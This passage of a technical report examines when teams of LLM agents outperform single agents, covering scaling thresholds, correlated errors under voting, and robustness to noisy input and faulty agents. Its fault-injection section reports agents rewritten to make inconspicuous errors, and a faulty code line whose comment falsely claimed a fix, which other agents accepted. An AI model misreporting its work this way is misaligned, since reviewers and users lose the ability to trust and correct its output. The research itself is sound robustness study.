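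The teams may also have been allowed more steps than the single agent. Kim and colleagues report matching the maximum number of steps and the reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 tokens per trial. But their appendix limits the single agent to 10 steps, while the settings allow a decentralized team 27 (three agents, three rounds and three steps per round) and a centralized team 45, not counting the orchestrator. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns and a centralized team 27.7. If the appendix is accurate, some of the gain on financial tasks may come from the extra steps. The PlanCraft losses would then be stronger evidence against using teams on that benchmark, because the teams did worse even with more steps available.

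### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that would tell a designer in advance whether to use a team. They fitted a regression, an equation that predicts success rates from properties of the model, the task and the team. In this equation, the effect of adding agents depends on how well a single agent already does:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236*P*,

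where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, and the number of agents is on a logarithmic scale. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that threshold, extra agents tend to make results worse. The likely reason is that a good single agent leaves few failures for a team to correct, while the costs of coordination remain.

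The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 model-benchmark combinations from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. These combinations are also part of the data behind the equation, so they are not a fully independent test. There are also clear exceptions. On Finance Agent, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone, just above the threshold, but 79% in centralized teams. On Terminal-Bench, single agents scored well below the threshold, yet centralized teams did worse. A low single-agent score leaves room for improvement, but a team can improve on it only if the work divides well.

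The exact figure of 45% deserves little weight. The 0.040 in the equation has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could lie some way above or below 45%. The −0.236 term is significant under an ordinary test (*p* = 0.004), but not under one that allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark (*p* = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding because the single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor in its own right. But its coefficient is positive and mostly reflects that all systems score higher on easier tasks. With only six benchmarks, it's also hard to separate the effect of the threshold from that of task structure, since PlanCraft is both sequential and above 45%.

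The equation fits weakly overall. In cross-validation, which tests an equation on data left out of the fitting, it explained 37% of the variation in success rates. A much simpler version, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. Kim and colleagues report that the full equation correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but these come from benchmarks used to fit it. When they tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation predicted that a hybrid team would do best for all three, but a centralized or decentralized team did best each time.

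In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version of the study, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. That seems right, and even as a practical rule it needs care. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench contributed only twenty tasks each, so the result for any single configuration is typically uncertain by 20 percentage points either way. Most of the models date from 2025, and stronger ones will have moved many tasks above the 45% threshold. If the rule holds, the tasks that suit teams are increasingly those that the best single agents still usually fail.

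### What the error factors measure

The study reports error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized teams. These factors come from traces, the full records of messages and actions in each run. They estimate how much extra work results from failures of coordination, so 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers.

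Kim and colleagues put a separate task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, at about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams, for example, failed 63.0% of the time on average and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralized teams the ratio of average failure rates is 1.01, so an orchestrator seems to prevent most of the extra failures without reducing the failure rate below a single agent's.

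Once the regression controls for other variables, the trace-level factor does not significantly predict performance (*p* = 0.658). It does interact significantly with the single agent's success rate (*p* = 0.022), with amplification associated with worse results where a single agent does well. Neither result is strong evidence, because Kim and colleagues calculated one factor per arrangement and used it for every benchmark, which gives the regression only five distinct values. It can hardly separate the effect of spreading errors from that of anything else that differs among the five arrangements, such as the number of messages.

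The breakdown by type of error shows more clearly what an orchestrator does. The baseline failed to use information established earlier in the task at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams. The rate of contradictions was 12.3% to 18.7% in the baseline and 9.1% in centralized teams. Independent teams showed little or no improvement on either. But coordination also introduced a new kind of error, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, whose agents had more channels to manage.

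### Large searches and large projects

If the strength of teams is breadth, they should do well at finding many separate items. Anthropic's research system fits this pattern, though much of its gain may come from using more tokens. A later experiment makes it easier to separate the effect of cooperation from that of extra computation.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a search for security flaws in fifteen open-source software projects. Forty-five agents received the same instructions, and each had its own machine and access to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned section of code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent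 agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

The team used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and the independent agents used about 310,000. However, the independent agents could search only the core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were elsewhere. Within those directories, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find, and independent agents could have been given the same freedom. Cooperation may still have helped, since the agents built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. The methods also complemented each other. They had only 12 flaws in common, and the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Neither method used a single agent to work through all the code, so the results only partly answer the original question about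 teams.

In this search, an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic also had teams build a text-based fantasy game in twelve hours, a task with many more dependencies. The games were all bad, whether the agents organized themselves, followed prescribed roles or took orders from a "CEO" agent. As teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a falling share of their proposed code changes, many of which conflicted. Teams running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 teams had both a high merge rate and substantial code sharing. Better models can evidently manage more dependencies, though even Sonnet 5's game was poor.

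Some very large projects do divide well. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents, using general tools and a shared database, reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written so that a computer can check every step. Kim and colleagues had found that the number of turns rises steeply with team size, and extrapolated from 7 turns for one agent to about 157 for a team of ten. They concluded that, under a fixed budget, teams larger than three or four leave each agent too little for reasoning. A project with a far larger budget avoids that limit. Formal mathematics also lets agents work in parallel on steps that depend on one another. Once a team has stated a lemma precisely, one agent can use it while another is still proving it, and the computer will reject a faulty proof.

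The ability to recognize a correct step may matter as much as the ability to divide the work. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Zou (2026) trained teams to develop their own ways to organize a discussion. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the teams averaged 66.7%, compared with 58.7% for their strongest member with the same amount of computation. Counting every problem that at least one member solved alone would give only 59.0%, so the teams must have solved some problems that no member solved alone. Across eight benchmarks, teams generally gained more over their strongest member where they were better at telling correct reasoning from incorrect (a rank correlation of 0.90). Eight benchmarks is a small sample, but the pattern would help explain why debate adds so little on multiple-choice questions where a persuasive wrong answer is hard to spot.

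*The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. On 23 very hard mathematics problems, independent agents solved 8 (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a system organized in phases solved 18 (78%). The phased system explores alternative approaches and has a team check each promising answer, which keeps it from settling early on one line of reasoning. How much of the improvement is due to cooperation depends on how much computation each arrangement used. Still, the gains came where the simpler system usually failed, as the threshold would suggest.

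### Advice to designers

Developers' advice has moved toward teams since 2024, but only for certain kinds of work. In *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, Neubig argued for one general agent on behalf of OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents. Neubig described a team with separate agents for planning, reproducing a fault, locating it, editing the code and verifying the repair. The verifier can't search for the relevant file itself because only the locating agent has the search tools. Summaries passed between the agents also lose details. Neubig proposed giving one capable model all the tools and combining the instructions, but still saw a use for teams where one agent holds privileged information or where agents represent different people.

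By 2026, OpenHands was recommending a team for some long tasks. When a single agent has stalled, OpenHands advises trying CAID, a method for coordinating several coding agents, before another single-agent run with a larger budget. The single agent still goes first, so this advice differs less from the earlier position than it might seem to.

Cognition, another developer of coding agents, has revised its advice in a similar way. Its *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) argued that every action carries unstated decisions, and that agents that can't see one another's work will make conflicting ones. For instance, two agents writing parts of the same program might assume different date formats. The article recommended a single agent with one continuous context. Its author, Yan, now reports success in *Multi-Agents* (2026) with teams in which several agents contribute ideas or analysis but the writing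 stays in a single thread. According to Yan, teams of agents writing in parallel remain rare in practice.

Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* makes a similar distinction. It recommends subagents when a task involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent pieces, and when a reviewer should start without the main agent's assumptions. It recommends keeping the work in the main loop when each step needs the full output of the previous one, when several changes affect the same file, or when the task is small. It also suggests subagents for a sequence of design, implementation and testing, which looks inconsistent with the advice on sequential work. The cases differ in what has to pass between the steps. A finished design may be short enough to hand over in full, but a long investigation with many half-tested ideas usually isn't.

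Designers may not have to make all these choices themselves. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) had expected people to design how agent teams are organized, much as they build companies, but now thinks AI can learn to organize work too. Zou's results support this view. The coding teams that slowed down when they chose their own tasks are a reason for caution, although they used older models and had no training in teamwork.

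For the merger report, current advice would favor having subagents read the filings and the news in parallel and one agent write the recommendation. If a single figure needs a quick check, the main agent should do it itself. If the filings agent finds the clause about the largest customer, the main agent should see the clause, not only a summary, because the recommendation may depend on its wording.

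## How errors add up and when redundancy cancels them

If one agent misreads the clause about the largest customer, the merger recommendation may be wrong even if every other agent did its part correctly. A long task gives a team many chances to make such a mistake. The usual remedy is redundancy, in which several agents vote on the same step. How well this works depends on whether different agents err independently enough for their errors to cancel, which is the second premise of the case for teams.

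### Chains and majorities

Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If a single wrong step ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that an error at one step doesn't change the odds at another, and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. The last assumption is often too pessimistic. For example, a coding agent can run its program and fix the bug if the program crashes.

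Now suppose that three agents do each step separately and plain code counts their votes. If each agent errs with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of them err is

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³ = 3*e*² − 2*e*³.

The first term covers the three ways exactly two agents can err, and the second covers the case in which all three do. With *e* = 0.01, the team gets about one step in 3,400 wrong, and its chance of completing all 100 steps rises to 97%. The formula counts a step as failed whenever two agents err, even if their wrong answers differ. The team makes 300 model calls instead of 100.

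Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A table in the filings might give the company's debt in thousands of dollars, with the unit in a heading that all three agents overlook. Suppose causes of this kind, which make all three agents give the same wrong answer, account for 30% of each agent's errors. They then strike 0.3% of steps, and each agent has a further 0.7% chance of an independent error. The team's failure rate per step is about

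0.003 + 3(0.007)² − 2(0.007)³ ≈ 0.00315,

which is more than ten times the rate with independent errors. Success over 100 steps falls to 73%.

| Arrangement | Failure rate per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1% | 37% |
| Three agents, independent errors | 0.03% | 97% |
| Three agents, 30% of errors shared | 0.31% | 73% |
| Unlimited agents, 30% of errors shared | 0.30% | 74% |

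Extra voters barely help in the last two rows, because the shared cause produces nearly all the remaining failures. A designer would have to remove that cause to do better, for example by having ordinary code read the units. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each agent is right 99% of the time in every row, and the 97% team and the 73% team would look the same.

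### Juries and programmers

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives its usual form: if voters are independent and each is better than chance, the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as the panel grows. On a yes-or-no question, if each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of nine voters is right 73% of the time. The effect reverses when each voter is right less than half the time. If three voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

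Software engineers applied the same reasoning in N-version programming. Separate programmers write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program without consulting one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million random inputs.

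Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On each of two inputs, eight versions failed. Some of the shared mistakes were gaps in understanding. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson concluded that multi-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but not that voting is useless.

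Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle through all three points, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them.

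Changing the coding tool, which usually also meant changing the developer, made only a modest difference. Among programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools.

Voting still reduced failures. Across every possible group of three programs, a group failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. However, one very bad program accounts for over half of the single programs' failures, and without it their average is about 173. Voting removed the mistakes that only that program made, but not the ones that programs shared. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest failed on an average of 416 inputs, close to the maximum of 419. Presumably, in most of the groups that failed, two of the three programs had the same fault.

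### A million steps without an error

Redundancy has worked best on a very long, very regular task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that errs once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand errors.

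The system, called MAKER, assigns each agent a single move. The agent, a call to the small model GPT-4.1 mini, receives the rules, a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next agent. No agent sees the rest of the history, so the context stays short however long the task becomes.

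Several agents attempt every move. The software collects answers until one of them leads every other by *k* votes, and only exact matches count as the same answer. The chance that the right answer wins follows from a symmetry. Assume the worst case, in which the right answer gets each vote with probability *p* and a single wrong answer gets all the others. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and reverse every vote. The reversed sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))*ᵏ* times as probable as the reversed one. Since every winning sequence has such a counterpart, these are also the odds that the right answer wins. The chance of getting all *s* steps right is therefore

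*P* = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)⁻*ˢ*.

If agents are right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. Each extra vote in the required lead, *k*, makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so *k* needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*. For a 90% chance of success, *k* rises from two to four as the task grows from a thousand steps to a million. The total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, slightly faster than the number of steps.

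The size of each agent's part matters much more. If each agent made *m* moves at a time, two answers would match only if all *m* moves matched, and the cost would rise by a factor of about 1/*p*^(*m* − 1). At 99% accuracy per move, blocks of 100 moves would cost 2.7 times as much as single moves, and blocks of 1,000 about 23,000 times as much.

Before counting votes, MAKER also rejects any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. Short responses were wrong about 0.1% of the time, but those over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Long responses were rare, so rejecting them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two such steps, but there were many more when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers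 instead of rejecting them.

With *k* = 3, the system solved the puzzle without error. Most steps needed only three votes, but one needed 18. In the sample responses that Meyerson and colleagues print for that step, two wrong answers make the same illegal move after misreading which disk is on top of a peg. They then record the resulting position differently, so the software counted their votes separately. If the agents had made that mistake more consistently, the wrong answer would have come closer to outvoting the right one.

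### What the method needs

The experiment shows that voting can make a simple procedure extremely reliable. It provides less evidence about whether models can find the procedure, because the researchers supplied the strategy in every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which includes working out a plan, from execution, and say that their experiment tests only execution. They also acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle, but their aim was to test language models on long tasks.

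The puzzle has other convenient properties. Each step has one correct answer, so simple code can check whether two answers agree. The position of the 20 disks contains everything the next agent needs to know, so a handoff loses no information. The steps are also nearly alike, so the average accuracy is a good guide to the accuracy of almost every step.

The last property matters because voting amplifies whatever the model tends to do. Suppose that on one step the model is right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise. With a required lead of three, the right answer wins that step 23% of the time, and with a lead of ten, less than 2%. One such step among a million would probably make the whole task fail, even though the average accuracy would look almost perfect. Increasing *k* to be safe would make that failure more likely.

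Most of the merger report lacks these properties. Agents could vote on the debt figure in each annual filing, but no one could write down in advance the steps that lead to a good recommendation. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose and vote on ways to break up multiplications of five- and six-digit numbers. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. The agents found the decompositions themselves, but each problem still had one right answer.

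It is also debatable how much of this success comes from teamwork. MAKER counts as a team under the rule about information flow, because each agent reads a position that another agent produced. But all the agents run on the same model and do the same job. The benefits come from short contexts and repeated sampling, and a single program would get the same benefits if it cleared its context after every move and voted on the next.

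### Do different models make different mistakes?

Repeated attempts by one model share its training and therefore many of its misconceptions. Using several models helps only if their errors differ. In the largest test of this, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with about 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

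Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. This is a problem for teams of leading models, which make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. Some of the agreement may be harmless. For example, if the answer key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong together for giving the right answer. Agreement on a wrong option also doesn't show how often both models are wrong.

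More recent studies measure the effect on voting directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli summarizes the overlap in the models' errors as an effective number of votes,

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

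where *k* is now the number of voters and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. It gives the number of independent voters whose average vote would be as variable as the panel's. If *ρ* is 0, every vote counts in full, and if *ρ* is 1, all the voters together count as one. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could exceed 2.6.

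All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted about 94%. Adjusting for human disagreement, to account for ambiguous sentences, explained only 7% of the shortfall, or about 14% with a finer adjustment. The panel included some older models, such as GPT-4o, but the leaderboard results give little reason to expect better models to be more independent.

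The same formula applies to repeated attempts by one model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as only 2.6 independent votes. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, did not fix this.

A single average correlation can also hide the most harmful failures, in which every model is wrong and no vote can select a right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. On a mathematics benchmark, all of them failed the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen explains the excess with a model much like the shared-cause arithmetic above, in which some questions cause all the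 language models to fail together.

Multiple-choice tests can hide this problem, because with enough models one of them may guess correctly. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, both with and without answer options. The number of questions that every model got wrong was zero with options and ten without. The result without options is more relevant to a merger report, which has no list of answers to choose from.

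### Mixing models from different developers

Using models from different developers does make their errors less correlated, but the gain can be surprisingly small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. If the two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

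*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and only the second depends on the correlation. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' judgments, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The researchers took these judgments from the models' internal activity, but errors in the models' written answers were about as correlated.

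A weaker partner can cancel most of the benefit of a lower *ρ*. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and *ρ* is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering *ρ* to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but if the more independent partner accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is 9.5%.

In a majority vote, weaker models can also outvote a stronger one. Chen formed every group of three from 15 models, and on a hard test the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a vote among 15 models, which scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

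These comparisons are somewhat unfair to voting, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the scores. A user with a new kind of task may not know which model is best, and voting gives some protection against a bad choice. The fairest test of diversity uses models of similar quality. Chen compared three votes from different models of similar quality with three votes from the best single model. The mixed group scored about 2.7 points higher on average, and the correlation between errors was 0.42 for the mixed group and 0.80 for repeated answers from the single model. On a mathematics benchmark the gain was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

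Choosing models for their differences appears to help a little more consistently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups selected for diversity with others of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, including 9.0 per 100 questions instead of 9.9 on MMLU-Pro. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, but mainly because the diverse groups more often failed to reach a majority and left the question unanswered. They also gave slightly fewer right answers on that benchmark. This trade is worthwhile if a person can check the unanswered questions, but much less so if the system has to act on its own.

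Results for code are similar. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. According to the summary in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), combining models made their failures less correlated, but reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt.

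*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also points out that different vendors train on much of the same public text and sometimes build on the same underlying models. An omission in the orchestrator's instructions would affect all the models, even if they were completely different. If agents discuss their answers before voting, they can develop new shared errors.

A different kind of check may therefore be more useful than another model. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) considers a generator that errs with probability *p* and a checker that misses errors at the same rate. If the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the chance that a mistake gets through is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1, this is 1% if the failures are independent and 3.7% if *ρ* = 0.3. Banu suggests checks based on formal rules or tools, since these need not fail the way a language model does. In the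 merger case, code that tests whether the balance sheet adds up could catch a debt figure a thousand times too small, even if every model had misread the heading.

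## Robustness to bad input, failed agents and heavy workloads

A team that votes reliably on a company's debt can still fail if the user mistypes the company's name, if the filings agent breaks down, or if the user wants 80 companies assessed instead of one. A system can withstand one of these disturbances but not another, so a claim that teams are robust is of little use unless it is about a specific disturbance.

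Comparing robustness requires a measure. Suppose bad input lowers a single agent's accuracy from 70% to 62% and a team's from 80% to 71%. The team loses more points, but it still scores higher with bad input than the single agent does with good input. Both keep about 89% of their original accuracy. The team is the better choice, but these figures are not evidence that teamwork protects against bad input.

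### Disturbed input

In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) found a pattern much like this example. They tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four mathematics benchmarks, from simple arithmetic to competition problems. Each "agent" was a separate attempt by the same model. Each model made up to 25 attempts per question, and plain code selected the most common answer. Under the rule about information flow, this is one model with voting, not a team, but it shows how much protection redundancy gives.

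The researchers altered the questions in several ways. They inserted random punctuation marks equal to 10%, 30% or 50% of the question's length. They also added typing errors to the words most important to the question, and used misspellings collected from Wikipedia's edit history. The table gives average accuracy across the models and benchmarks.

| Questions | 1 agent | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
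| Clean | 68.8% | 76.0% | 78.9% |
| Light punctuation noise (10%) | 67.2% | 74.1% | 76.9% |
| Heavy punctuation noise (50%) | 65.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| Targeted typing errors | 66.9% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| Wikipedia misspellings | 60.6% | 67.4% | 70.2% |

Ten agents answered misspelled questions slightly more accurately than one agent answered clean ones, but misspellings still lowered accuracy by 8.2 points with one agent and 8.7 with ten. Alavi and colleagues say that five to ten agents largely neutralize punctuation noise, which is true only in the sense that the extra agents made up for the lost accuracy. The extra agents raised accuracy on clean questions just as much, and the gap between clean questions and those with heavy punctuation noise grew from 3.6 points to 4.2.

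The likely reason is that all the agents read the same damaged question, so their errors are correlated. Suppose nine agents vote on a question with one tempting wrong answer. If typos lower each agent's chance of being right from 95% to 85%, the vote's accuracy stays above 99%. If they lower each agent's chance from 70% to 30%, the vote's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. Voting reduces the loss from mild damage but increases the loss from severe damage, and over many questions the two effects can roughly cancel.

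Voting can reveal harm from noisy input that a single agent's random mistakes had hidden. On the easiest benchmark, one Llama 3.1 agent scored about 75% with or without heavy punctuation noise. With 25 agents, accuracy rose to 100% on the clean questions but only to 93% on the noisy ones. The average gap between clean and noisy questions stayed nearly constant as agents were added, but the change differed between models. On grade-school word problems, going from one agent to 25 widened the gap for misspelled questions from 16 to 25 points with Mistral 7B, the weakest model, and narrowed it from 17 to 14 with Gemma 3 12B.

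One of these word problems shows how a misspelling can mislead every agent at once. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. In the damaged version, "with four" became "Width four", and the model interpreted four as the number of muffins and answered $26. The misspellings are real, but about two in five words of this question were wrong, which is more than most users would get wrong. The study tested only voting, so it doesn't show whether an agent that first corrected the question, or asked the user about it, would close the gap.

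False information in the input has a similar effect. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, added factual errors to questions that require facts from several documents. They tested six team designs and three Qwen models, placing the errors either in the input shared by all agents or in one agent's input. Depending on the model, a shared error lowered the teams' average accuracy by 16 to 27 points, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4.

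Team design still mattered when the error was shared. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% on clean input to 8% in a mesh of interconnected agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a team whose agents exchanged feedback over a fixed number of rounds.

### Failed agents

The small loss from an error in one agent's input suggests that the other agents can often make up for it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested this with fault injection, deliberately corrupting a component or message to see whether the system recovers. They put one faulty agent into each of six published systems, running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made inconspicuous errors or intercepted its messages and corrupted a fifth of the lines. The other agents received no warning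 of the errors.

With one faulty agent, linear teams, in which each agent passes its work to the next, lost an average of 23.7 points. Flat teams, whose agents talk back and forth, lost 10.5, and hierarchical teams lost 5.5. The average loss was largest in programming, at 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 in translation, where a small mistake rarely ruins the whole result. Without faults, the teams scored about 5 points higher than a single agent, so one faulty member could cancel the benefit of having a team.

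Duplicated work explains the resilience of hierarchical teams better than the hierarchy itself does. In one of the two hierarchical systems, two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides between them, so if one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of hierarchical teams to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer.

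In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed, removed or altered messages between agents in over 29,000 runs on web, programming and office tasks. Their hierarchical team, which had a supervisor and one worker with no spare copy of either, succeeded in 3.2% of the disturbed runs. A sequential team succeeded in 3.3%. A third design, which they call flat, succeeded in 53.0%. It was the same sequential chain plus a direct line that carried the worker's evidence to the agent making the final decision.

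Nearly all of this advantage appeared when the fault occurred during the handoff of finished evidence. If the original request never reached the worker, the second line had no evidence to carry, and the three designs did about equally badly. Switching to the flat design rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

The 53% figure comes from a favorable setup, because the researchers placed the second line where the fault could not reach it. Their scoring also somewhat exaggerates the failures of the other designs, because on some tasks a run with a correct answer still counted as a failure if the expected evidence did not arrive.

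Being able to look again also gives an agent a form of backup when input is lost. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs of tasks in a website's administration pages where an observation from the site failed to reach the agents. The agents later obtained another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

Incomplete messages were harder to notice than missing ones. Among failures with complete records, 76% of those caused by partial messages gave no immediate warning, while those caused by a missing evidence message always gave one. In the merger case, the orchestrator can ask for the filings agent's report again if it never arrives, but a report that arrives without the paragraph on the largest customer may look complete.

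### Where the fault sits

The hierarchical teams in Huang and colleagues' main comparison had an easier test in one respect, because the faulty agent was always a debater or a problem solver and never the judge. A separate test with other systems suggests that faults higher in the hierarchy do more damage. In Camel, a two-agent system, programming accuracy was 29.3% when the faulty agent wrote the code and 25.3% when it gave the instructions. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, accuracy was 26.8% with a faulty engineer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager.

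*From Spark to Fire* (2026) offers a mathematical reason why errors at central agents do more damage. It models a team as a network in which an error at first grows in proportion to the centrality of the agent where it starts. It measures centrality by the principal eigenvector of the network's connection matrix, which gives an agent a high value if its neighbors also have high values. If an orchestrator has equally strong links to *m* workers, its value is √*m* times a worker's. With nine workers, an error at the orchestrator starts with three times the weight of an error at one worker. In the paper's experiments with LangGraph, a framework for building agents, errors at the central agent caused system-wide failure every time.

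Designers can limit the damage by adding checks. Huang and colleagues tried instructing every agent to challenge what it received, and adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In a three-agent programming team, a faulty coder lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0%. However, an inspector that handles every message is also a central agent, and the researchers did not test a faulty inspector.

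Checks work better when errors are obvious. In some runs, an obvious injected error led another agent to request a correction, and the team then fixed an older mistake as well. Subtle errors were more dangerous. When a faulty line of code carried a comment that the bug had been fixed, other agents accepted the line.

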